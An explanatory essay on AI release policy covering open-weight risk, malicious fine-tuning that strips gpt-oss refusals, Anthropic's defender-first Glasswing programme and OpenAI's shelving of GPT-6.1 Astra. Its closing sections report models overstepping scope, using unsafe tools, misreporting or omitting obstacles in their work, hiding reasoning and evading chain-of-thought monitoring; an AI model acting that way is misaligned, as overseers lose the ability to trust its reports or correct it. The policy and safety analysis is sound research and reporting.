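People who have a model's weights can study its internal workings, alter it, and rerun an old experiment on exactly the same system. Users of a hosted model can do these things only as far as the developer allows. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that developers of closed models regularly retire them, so nobody can repeat earlier studies that used them. Safety filters can also block legitimate research. One group needed models without filters to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech. But some research, such as tracing where a model's biases came from, requires the training data as well as the weights.

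*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) is an example of independent scrutiny. Agarwal tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a first-party service with the provider's filter switched on, and then tested the official weights on someone else's servers with no such filter. Using both setups helps an auditor separate the model's behaviour from the filter's effect, which is rarely possible with a closed model. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the model reasoned before answering only in the first setup.

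Local control matters most to organisations that can't send their data elsewhere, such as hospitals and banks. Another advantage, which the UK government's AI Security Institute mentions in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, is that the provider can't change or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded and built on. How many people benefit depends on the size of the model. OpenAI's smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. For Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 or more specialised chips. Most small organisations couldn't run that themselves and would have to rent it from a hosting company.

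Wide release also reaches defenders whom no company would select. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. A volunteer who maintains a minor software library and a small town's IT department are both unlikely to get onto such a list, but attackers can harm both. Vetting is also hard because a request to find flaws in software looks much the same whoever makes it. Kapoor and colleagues note that a closed model's provider must guess whether the purpose is legitimate. OpenAI resolved this for Astra by having the standard version refuse advanced security tasks, so honest users outside its trusted-access programme can't get help with those tasks either.

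Open models can be cheaper as well. AISI calculated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open models, though V4-Pro did not get as far. Attackers would pay the same low prices. Open models are not always cheap, however. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) put the price of Kimi K3 close to that of Anthropic's mid-tier models.

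The last argument concerns the power of closed-model developers, who alone decide what their models will and won't do for users. Kapoor and colleagues think more people should have a say as the public comes to get its information through these models. They also worry about many products depending on one model and sharing its faults. They compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, attacks that endangered huge numbers of computers because so many relied on the same kinds of processor. Open weights let companies adapt a model to their own needs, which could make such shared failures less severe. The paper concedes that open weights do much less about concentration among chip makers and data centre owners.

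Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes a national version of this argument. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* quotes an essay in which he calls for the United States and its allies to lead in open models by easing the rules for American developers. He doubts that restricting foreign open models would work. Meta released its own open model at the same time, so he was also arguing for his company's interests.

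### Marginal risk

These benefits might not outweigh the harm if open models made serious attacks much easier. OpenAI considered this in 2019 when it asked what GPT-2 added to existing tools, but the current version of the argument comes from Kapoor and colleagues. They measure marginal risk, which is the risk open models add beyond that of closed models and older technology. For example, a model that gives instructions anyone can find with a search engine may add little danger, even if its answer is alarming.

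Their framework has six steps. They applied it to automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find flaws in other software.

| Step | Their answer in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws they can attack |
| Describe the existing risk | Attackers need only one good flaw, and they already have automated tools for finding flaws |
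| Describe the existing defences | Defenders layer their protections, scan their own software and pay people who report flaws |
| Look for evidence of added risk | They knew of no attacker who had succeeded at this with an open model |
| Ask how easily defences could adapt | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems |
| State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, invest in using them, and the balance with attackers does not shift dramatically |

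"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" found that the marginal risk from open models was low for automated vulnerability detection. Its framework doesn't always favour release, however. For sexual images made of people without their consent, the paper found considerable marginal risk, because open image models had already caused documented harm and good defences were hard to find. It also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. This did not make those six wrong, but none was enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk.

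Two of the answers in the table need to be reconsidered in 2026. In 2024 there was little evidence that open models could help attackers much. Since then, Kimi K3 has completed a simulated attack on a company network by itself. This is evidence of ability, not misuse, but it makes the lack of known misuse less reassuring.

The assumption about defenders is also harder to maintain. If everyone can download the same weights on the same day, defenders no longer have a better model than attackers. They still know their own systems better, so the conclusion depends on whether that advantage is large enough. Even with good answers, the framework can't settle the release decision. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits of release and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

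### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Developers of earlier open models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. That test covers only the released version, which an attacker can retrain. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore retrained the larger model themselves before the release, using OpenAI's own training methods, in a process they called malicious fine-tuning (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

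They imagined an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could train the model further but could not build one like it from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and it kept its general abilities.

They then trained it for harm in two areas. In biology, the model practised answering questions while browsing the web, and learned to find errors that another model had planted in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, it used a command-line terminal to work on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. The researchers blocked websites that contained the solutions.

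They compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold. In biology, they also compared them with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other tests. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model with browsing.

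The cyber training achieved very little. The model remained below o3 on the harder challenges, and every model scored zero on five simulated networks unless it received hints. Most of its failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on promising approaches, not from a lack of security knowledge. It would need an estimated 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching copied code in private, but probably not when trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

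OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed these results before the release and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either area. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because existing ones came close on most tests. Wallace and colleagues write that the findings contributed to the decision to release, along with threat models and the available safeguards.

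This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, but the comparison has errors in both directions. The researchers did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But their training data was small and contained no real zero-days, and they used simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more from the model than they did. The margin of safety may also have been thin, since OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss.

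Wallace and colleagues identify a deeper problem with marginal risk, which is that small increases add up. If five developers in turn each release a model that scores four points higher than the best open model before it, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they have raised the score by 20 points. The paper therefore recommends judging absolute risk as well, because a series of such releases could bring open models to High or Critical.

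### What open-weight developers published in 2026

OpenAI hoped that other developers would find the method useful. DeepSeek (2026) published the weights of its V4 models in April with a long technical report on their design, training and performance. The report has no section on dangerous capabilities, and an independent analysis, *DeepSeek V4*, describes it as silent on safety. DeepSeek (2026) also issued a model card that covers the licence, intended uses and training data but gives no safety test results. These documents don't show whether DeepSeek tested V4 for dangerous capabilities and kept the results private, or didn't test it.

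Outside testers filled part of the gap. AISI found V4-Pro about as capable on short cyber tasks as a closed model released five months earlier. The model occasionally refused, but the testers got around this by asking again.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. In its launch post, Moonshot reported dozens of benchmark scores but no tests of dangerous capabilities, though it warned that the model can be too proactive and may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. Moonshot later published a 47-page technical report. *Kimi K3*, a set of notes by Diogenes / Oratis on that report, mentions a cyber-capability evaluation but doesn't make clear who carried it out.

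Two government bodies, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had by then tested K3 themselves. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before the deadline for the weights. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test that OpenAI also used for Astra, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the leading open model in June. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, which the best models did on an average of 20 of 41 tasks.

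In a simulated attack with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, on a network with no active defenders. Its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any part of the attack.

Whether K3 added much risk depends on which models it is compared with. It was well behind the best closed models, but the agencies had tested the American ones with their safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do. K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, which an attacker could already download. If Moonshot had applied OpenAI's question about advancing the open frontier to cybersecurity, it would have struggled to answer no.

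Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the licence requires some hosting businesses to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot and some large products to display its branding. These terms protect Moonshot's revenue and reputation but do nothing to keep the model from attackers.

On 10 August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model trained from the larger, closed Muse family. Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends it for private, local use. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* describes the tests, risk thresholds and launch decision process for Muse Spark, a closed model. Glimmer did better on general benchmarks than two open models of similar size, but those results are weak evidence about whether it has dangerous abilities. SiliconANGLE reports that Meta's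 board is adopting a structure that will let it define safety criteria for the company's evaluations.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The most common objection is that a mistake with open weights is permanent. If someone discovers next year how to draw more capability out of a model, every existing copy becomes more dangerous, and the developer can't patch or withdraw those copies. For this reason, AISI describes the risk of misuse from dangerous open models as persistent and irreversible.

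Supporters of release reply that recalling one model achieves little when attackers can turn to another with about the same capability. This is a good reply for a model like gpt-oss, which had near equals in most tests, but it fails for the first open model with a dangerous ability, because no open substitute exists yet. By releasing that model, its developer makes an irreversible choice for everyone, including people who would have preferred to wait.

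Developers can easily reduce this risk by offering a hosted version before they publish the weights. Moonshot left 11 days between the two, which was long enough for two governments to run some tests, although the hosting arrangements limited which tests they could use. A longer gap would give testers more time and still end in an open release.

### Safeguards that anyone can remove

A related objection is that the developer's protections don't last once the weights are released. Wallace and colleagues removed gpt-oss's refusals with a short stage of extra training. Classifiers and account monitoring don't carry over either, because they run on the developer's servers.

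One argument for wide release is that safeguards on closed models also fail. Even Astra complied with some of the jailbreak prompts in OpenAI's test. But imperfect safeguards on a hosted model still make an attacker's work harder, because OpenAI can monitor those users, improve its classifiers and close accounts.

Another reply is that developers could leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. OpenAI tried a mild version of this by roughly halving several biology datasets for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. The filter had no visible effect, though a stricter one might work better.

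The better reply is to release only models that would be acceptable even if attackers removed every safeguard. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss followed this reasoning. The same reasoning also limits the case for open release. If a retrained model reaches High, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before deployment, and it is hard to see what safeguards could meet that requirement once the weights are public. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach that level if progress continued at a similar pace. They wrote that safe releases would then probably require new methods, such as ways to stop people from retraining a model for certain tasks.

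### What would weaken the case

The strongest evidence against this view would be documented attacks that depended on an open model, especially if the attackers could not have succeeded with older tools or a jailbroken closed model. Investigators may struggle to find such cases, since nobody monitors a model running on a private machine. A lack of reports is therefore weaker evidence that no such attacks have happened than it would be for a hosted service.

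The case would also be weaker if open models fell much further behind closed ones, because withholding a model would then give defenders more time. Recent tests suggest the gap is narrowing instead. AISI put the lag in cybersecurity at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on a set of long cyber tasks described in Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and K3, an open model, has since solved some too, though less reliably than the best closed models.

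The argument about overlooked defenders has the least evidence behind it. It holds only if small organisations use open models to find flaws and fix them before attackers exploit them. If most of these organisations lack the staff to do this, wide release could help their attackers more than it helps them.

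## The case for giving defenders access first

The case for wide release depends partly on small organisations finding and fixing their security flaws before attackers exploit them. Some people doubt this will happen if everyone gets the model on the same day, so they favour a defender-first window, in which selected defenders have the model before the public does.

The case for giving defenders access first starts from the fact that an attacker needs only one flaw in a program, while a defender has to worry about all of them. *The zero-days are numbered*, by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, traces this imbalance to the effort of searching. Automated tools have long missed some flaws that a skilled person can find. An attacker could therefore spend months searching one part of a program, but no defender could search every part that thoroughly. A model that finds all these flaws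 with little effort removes the attacker's advantage. Mozilla also thinks the flaws in a well-designed program are finite. If so, defenders who get the model early can find and fix them, leaving far fewer for attackers who get it later.

Defenders would have to work quickly. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic said it expected many other developers to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those developers could release them without safeguards against misuse.

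*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) had already proposed letting people use an AI system, usually on the developer's servers, without giving them the information they would need to copy or alter it. The aim was for the developer to keep control over how the system is used.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders access first through Project Glasswing, which it announced on 7 April 2026 together with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model. They could use it to look for flaws in their own code and in open-source software, test compiled programs without the source code, secure devices, and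 run penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses.

Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model, after which they would pay. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. By then, Anthropic had already been running the model for several weeks. One flaw it found with the model had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

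The partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May, according to the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Outsiders can't check most of these counts, because Anthropic and its partners held back the details until users had time to install the fixes.

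Firefox 150, released in April, contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as opening a web page, could trigger the flaw, not that anyone has a working attack. Mozilla generally doesn't build attacks to check whether flaws can be exploited, and an attacker would usually have to combine several flaws to get through Firefox's layers of defence.

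It's harder to say how much of this came from early access. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026. But it had first built its search system around Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, and had already found serious flaws with it. The system lets the model write and run test cases, which filters out false alarms, and then passes the bugs to engineers. An earlier scan with Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148, less than a tenth of the later figure, but Mozilla greatly improved its methods in between, so the change of model doesn't explain the whole increase. More than 100 people also contributed code, which few organisations could match.

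### From flaws found to flaws fixed

Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and they can't assign 100 people to a problem. Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and passes its findings to outside security firms, which reproduce each flaw and write a report for the maintainers. Anthropic follows coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means telling the maintainers first and the public after a fix or a deadline, usually 90 days.

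Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, preserves the early figures for reports and patches.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
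| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

(The November figures include flaws that other Claude models found.)

By November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and the backlog of reported flaws without a known patch had grown from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Most findings had not reached a maintainer. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 as real, but Anthropic had sent out only 1,862 reports after this check, partly because it lacked the capacity to write more. It sent another 3,225 without the outside check, in some cases because maintainers had asked it to.

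Anthropic may be undercounting patches, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and the newest reports were still within the 90-day window. Organisations that own the code seem to patch it faster. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product for scanning code, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. They used Opus 4.7, a public model, so their success also supports the case for wide release.

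In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), of the security company VulnCheck, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's more detailed ledger of findings about five months into the project. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger showed only 202. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic's headline counts of serious open-source flaws rely on Claude's ratings, so they are probably too high.

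Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that over nine in ten reviewed findings were real, because the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. That comparison is weaker evidence, because fixes take time and the 245 withdrawn findings were about 9% of the 2,736 in the ledger.

### How the window closed

Anthropic expanded the group of defenders with access before it offered a model of this class to everyone. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

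Nine weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic released the same model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the public. When its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or possible distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious and accepted that they would catch some harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Claude Mythos 5 had the cyber safeguards lifted, and at first only people who already had Mythos Preview could use it.

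If those classifiers hold up, the public got most of the model's abilities in June, but not its strongest hacking abilities. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for weaknesses, and in over 1,000 hours they didn't find a universal jailbreak (a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests). AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent such jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

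On 2 June the company wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. Seven days later it judged that its safeguards were strong enough. It was presumably close to finishing the work, but the timing makes it hard to know what standard the safeguards had to meet.

After an interruption ordered by the US government, Anthropic restored access and kept widening it. In August it began offering more people the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest users are those who can prompt a model directly and steer it towards harm. Claude Security customers can have Mythos 5 scan code they own. They get back a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but cannot ask for an attack.

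Defenders also lose their head start when another developer builds an equal model. AISI has since rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about the level of Mythos Preview on its cyber tests. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, as AISI estimated, one would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. This is a rough projection, and Kimi K3 was still well short of the best closed models in July. But if the projection is about right, anyone could download such a model while most of the flaws reported to open-source maintainers were still unpatched.

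### How developers vet defenders

On 6 October Anthropic opened an expanded application scheme with three tiers of access and moved Glasswing's members into the highest tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms.

| Tier | Main uses | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
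| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, building exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

An independent researcher who wants Defense Access needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A penetration-testing firm applying for Red Team Access must provide evidence of its competence, such as a recent credit for discovering a published flaw, and attest that it runs background checks. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. At every tier, Anthropic bans extortion and denial-of-service attacks, and it generally retains users' data to look for misuse.

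OpenAI also vets people before giving them access to its less restricted models. In June 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was already using a two-tier system for security researchers and organisations (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*). Liu, who enrolled in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, describes Anthropic's programme as similar (*Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*).

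OpenAI divides access to GPT-6 Astra by function. Through its Daybreak Blue programme, it planned to give more defenders the advanced security functions that the standard version refuses.

### Trusted access in biology

Biologists face a similar problem, because the skills that help design a gene therapy can also help design a dangerous virus. Anthropic tested its models on adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models, which Anthropic had not explicitly trained for the task, did this better than specialised protein models.

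Fable 5 therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests, including many harmless ones, to the older model. Anthropic planned to give a small number of researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still in place. It has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program that lets vetted researchers apply for newer models, such as the one described in *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

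Shevlane points to an older form of controlled access in biology. Some laboratories print DNA to order, and they need to screen orders so that customers get useful material but not the means to make a weapon.

The verification programme resembles the mechanism that the US biosecurity board found missing in 2012, though the board wanted to share a text with health officials and Anthropic is giving researchers access to a tool. But the programme doesn't give defenders the head start that Glasswing did. A software company can fix a flaw and send users the update within days. A vaccine usually takes years to develop, much longer than the lead Anthropic expected to have over its rivals. Vetting researchers lets useful work continue while the public model stays restricted, but it doesn't make the restriction safe to lift a few months later.

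### Who gets chosen

Glasswing's launch partners were all American, and most were very large companies. Anthropic presented the project partly as a reason for the United States and its allies to keep a lead in AI. A small hospital is poorly placed to lobby the company for access, as Axios reported organisations had been doing for two months by June.

The usual defence of this selection is that flaws in shared software endanger everyone who uses it, so when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes one, the fix also protects people who have never heard of Glasswing. This is a good argument for widely used programs, but such fixes do little for a water company whose own network is badly set up, or for software that people use in only one country.

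The October programme addresses more of the objection, because a lone maintainer can now apply. Shevlane also argues that structured access need not concentrate power in technology companies, since governments could regulate decisions about access or developers could hand those decisions to someone else. For now, Anthropic makes them. A foreign electricity company that wants Specialized Access has to satisfy both an American company and the American government.

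### Whether maintainers can keep up

Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. False alarms make the problem worse. Garrity recounts that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer project curl, received five findings from Mythos. Three were false positives, one was a bug with no security consequences, and one was a real vulnerability. According to CyberScoop, the security organisations Cloud Security Alliance, SANS Institute and OWASP jointly warned that attackers using AI are likely to overwhelm defenders in the near term.

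Attackers might have found the flaws even if nobody had reported them, but that is a better argument for paying people to fix flaws than for sending them longer lists. Anthropic has moved some way in this direction. Many Glasswing partners use its model to write patches, and in August it announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source projects. But the credits pay for the use of Claude, and a volunteer still has to check that a patch works and doesn't break something else.

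### Whether access will leak

Glasswing includes some 200 organisations, and at least a few will probably be careless. If each had the 25 users that Specialized Access allows, 5,000 people could use the model, and a thief would need only one of their accounts. Even Anthropic had trouble keeping the model secret. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that a draft announcement leaked through a badly configured publishing system.

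A stolen account is much less serious than stolen weights, because Anthropic can monitor what the thief does and close the account. Anthropic also requires multi-factor authentication, and users at the highest tier must work on managed devices with malware protection. These controls shorten the time a thief has, but the thief will still know about any flaws already found. Anthropic's own records are another target, since they describe thousands of confirmed flaws that maintainers haven't fixed yet.

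### Whether it was mostly publicity

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, is blunter about Anthropic's motives, calling the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He rejects the idea that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects to the lack of patches and to Anthropic asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic clearly had something to gain. A model that its developer won't sell to the public sounds impressive, and well-known companies that try it with free credits may become paying customers.

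Schneier may be partly right about finding flaws, since Anthropic itself says that public models can find large numbers of them. It claims Mythos Preview has a clearer advantage in finding the most sophisticated flaws and in exploiting them. AISI's tests give some independent support to the claim about exploitation, because Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks.

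There is also a good reason for the secrecy, since the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. In the meantime, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash for each finding, which is a short code computed from the finding's description. Once the description is public, anyone can recompute the code and check that Anthropic hasn't changed the text. The hash doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious. Mozilla's account is better evidence of that, because its engineers had to fix what the model found and have published some of the bug reports. The account suggests that Glasswing can make software safer as well as being good publicity.

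### What would show that a window had worked

The most direct evidence would come from attacks. If attackers with equally good models break into Glasswing members less often than into similar organisations without early access, the window probably helped. The comparison would have to allow for how well each organisation was defended before April 2026, since Anthropic chose many members with strong security teams.

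Researchers could also run newer models on the same software. If those models find few serious flaws in the parts of Firefox that Mythos Preview searched, the result would support Mozilla's claim that defenders can exhaust the supply of flaws. If each new model finds hundreds more in the same old code, defenders would need another period of early access every time models improve.

Fixing a flaw early helps most if an attacker would otherwise have found it, so it matters how often different people and models find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 findings that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. This shows searches overlap, but 18 cases are too few to estimate how often.

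Users also have to install the patches. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, but the company warns that the fix may not be widely installed. A better measure would be the share of serious flaws fixed on users' machines by the day attackers get an equally capable model.

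## The case for keeping a model in-house, and whether that contains the risk

Vetting users, as Anthropic did for Project Glasswing, protects against people with bad intentions. It does much less when the model goes beyond its instructions, because the model can take an action nobody authorised even when an honest engineer gives it an ordinary task. People who worry about this would keep such a model in-house until its developer understands how it behaves.

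Part of the case for keeping a model in-house is that release is hard to undo, even for a hosted model. A developer can shut the model down but can't reverse what it has already done in customers' systems, or take back answers that competitors have used to train their own models. If the developer holds the model back and the worry turns out to be unfounded, it can still release the model a few months later.

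They also doubt that good test results are enough to predict how a model will behave elsewhere. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argued in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that models were approaching the risk thresholds companies had set, and that some future releases would have to be refused. Most of the alarming behaviour had appeared in controlled settings, but they thought it would be difficult to anticipate every form such behaviour could take outside those settings.

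### Keeping models in-house or not training them

Axios published an account of this debate on 24 November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). It cites more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with discussions at the two companies. They describe unreleased models that are far more powerful than anything on sale and difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests.

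The sources attribute the risk to two trends. Developers increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and a capable model may find that it can earn a reward by getting around a safety rule. Monitoring is also becoming less reliable, because some internal models reportedly hide their reasoning or write a misleading version to satisfy the people checking it.

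People who accept this diagnosis disagree about what to do. Some would stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only inside the company, while others would stop training new ones. They differ largely over where the danger comes from. Keeping a model in-house removes most of the danger if it comes mainly from how customers use the model. But if the danger comes from the model's own actions, it begins as soon as a training run gives the model tools to act with, long before anyone discusses a launch.

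Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, that less careful rivals would carry on, would also apply if only one company stopped. OpenAI's proposed industry-wide limits fall between the two remedies. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Jakub Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring models, such as a successor to reading the chain of thought. He expects new abilities to emerge as models get better at predicting text, but OpenAI doesn't know which ones and may not be testing for them. This supports a halt before training, since a company can't prepare safeguards for an ability it hasn't anticipated.

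Anonymity may make Mills's sources more candid, but it also prevents readers from judging their roles or motives. Some work outside the companies, and two dozen people can't show what thousands of employees think. Public evidence supports parts of their account. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reads OpenAI's published figures as showing a further gap between its latest public model and its next internal one. OpenAI has also reported that its models can evade monitoring in some tests. There is much less evidence for the claim that control may be impossible.

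Politicians reacted within hours. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wanted Americans to hear directly from these employees. Stopping altogether already had support in Congress. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* notes that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed 20-year prison terms for people who develop superintelligence.

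### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had already held back one model because of its conduct. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within its scope and authorisation, or in how it described its work to users (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

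Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, describes tests in which the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor.

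Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness, on which GPT-6.1 Astra had improved. Suppose a user asks a model to repair a program, but the model isn't allowed to open one of the files. The user wants the model to explain the problem and ask how to proceed. A lazy model gives up instead, and an overly persistent one looks for another way in. Training that rewards a model for finishing difficult tasks can discourage it from stopping to ask.

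Weeks earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with corresponding safeguards despite rating it Critical in cybersecurity, so the model's capabilities were not what prevented its release. Classifiers and vetted access can limit what customers request, but they do little to stop a model from misreporting its work to an honest customer.

### What GPT-6.2 fixed and what it didn't

The delay was short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, 50 days after it confirmed the decision on 6.1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the new Astra for complex professional work, at prices 20% below GPT-6 Astra's. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026) reported that on 23 November the company began offering paying customers worldwide a version of Sol in ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

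It is unclear how far OpenAI had solved the problem. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. One of Jain's complaints about 6.1 was similar. The card compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra, so 6.2 may still be much better than the model OpenAI shelved.

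The new Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. thezvi argues that an unchanged alignment score is bad news, because the tests become more misleading as models get better at spotting them. OpenAI responded with more monitoring for misaligned behaviour and stronger containment in its own training and testing. It also restricted the version that refuses the fewest cybersecurity requests to a small, separately approved group.

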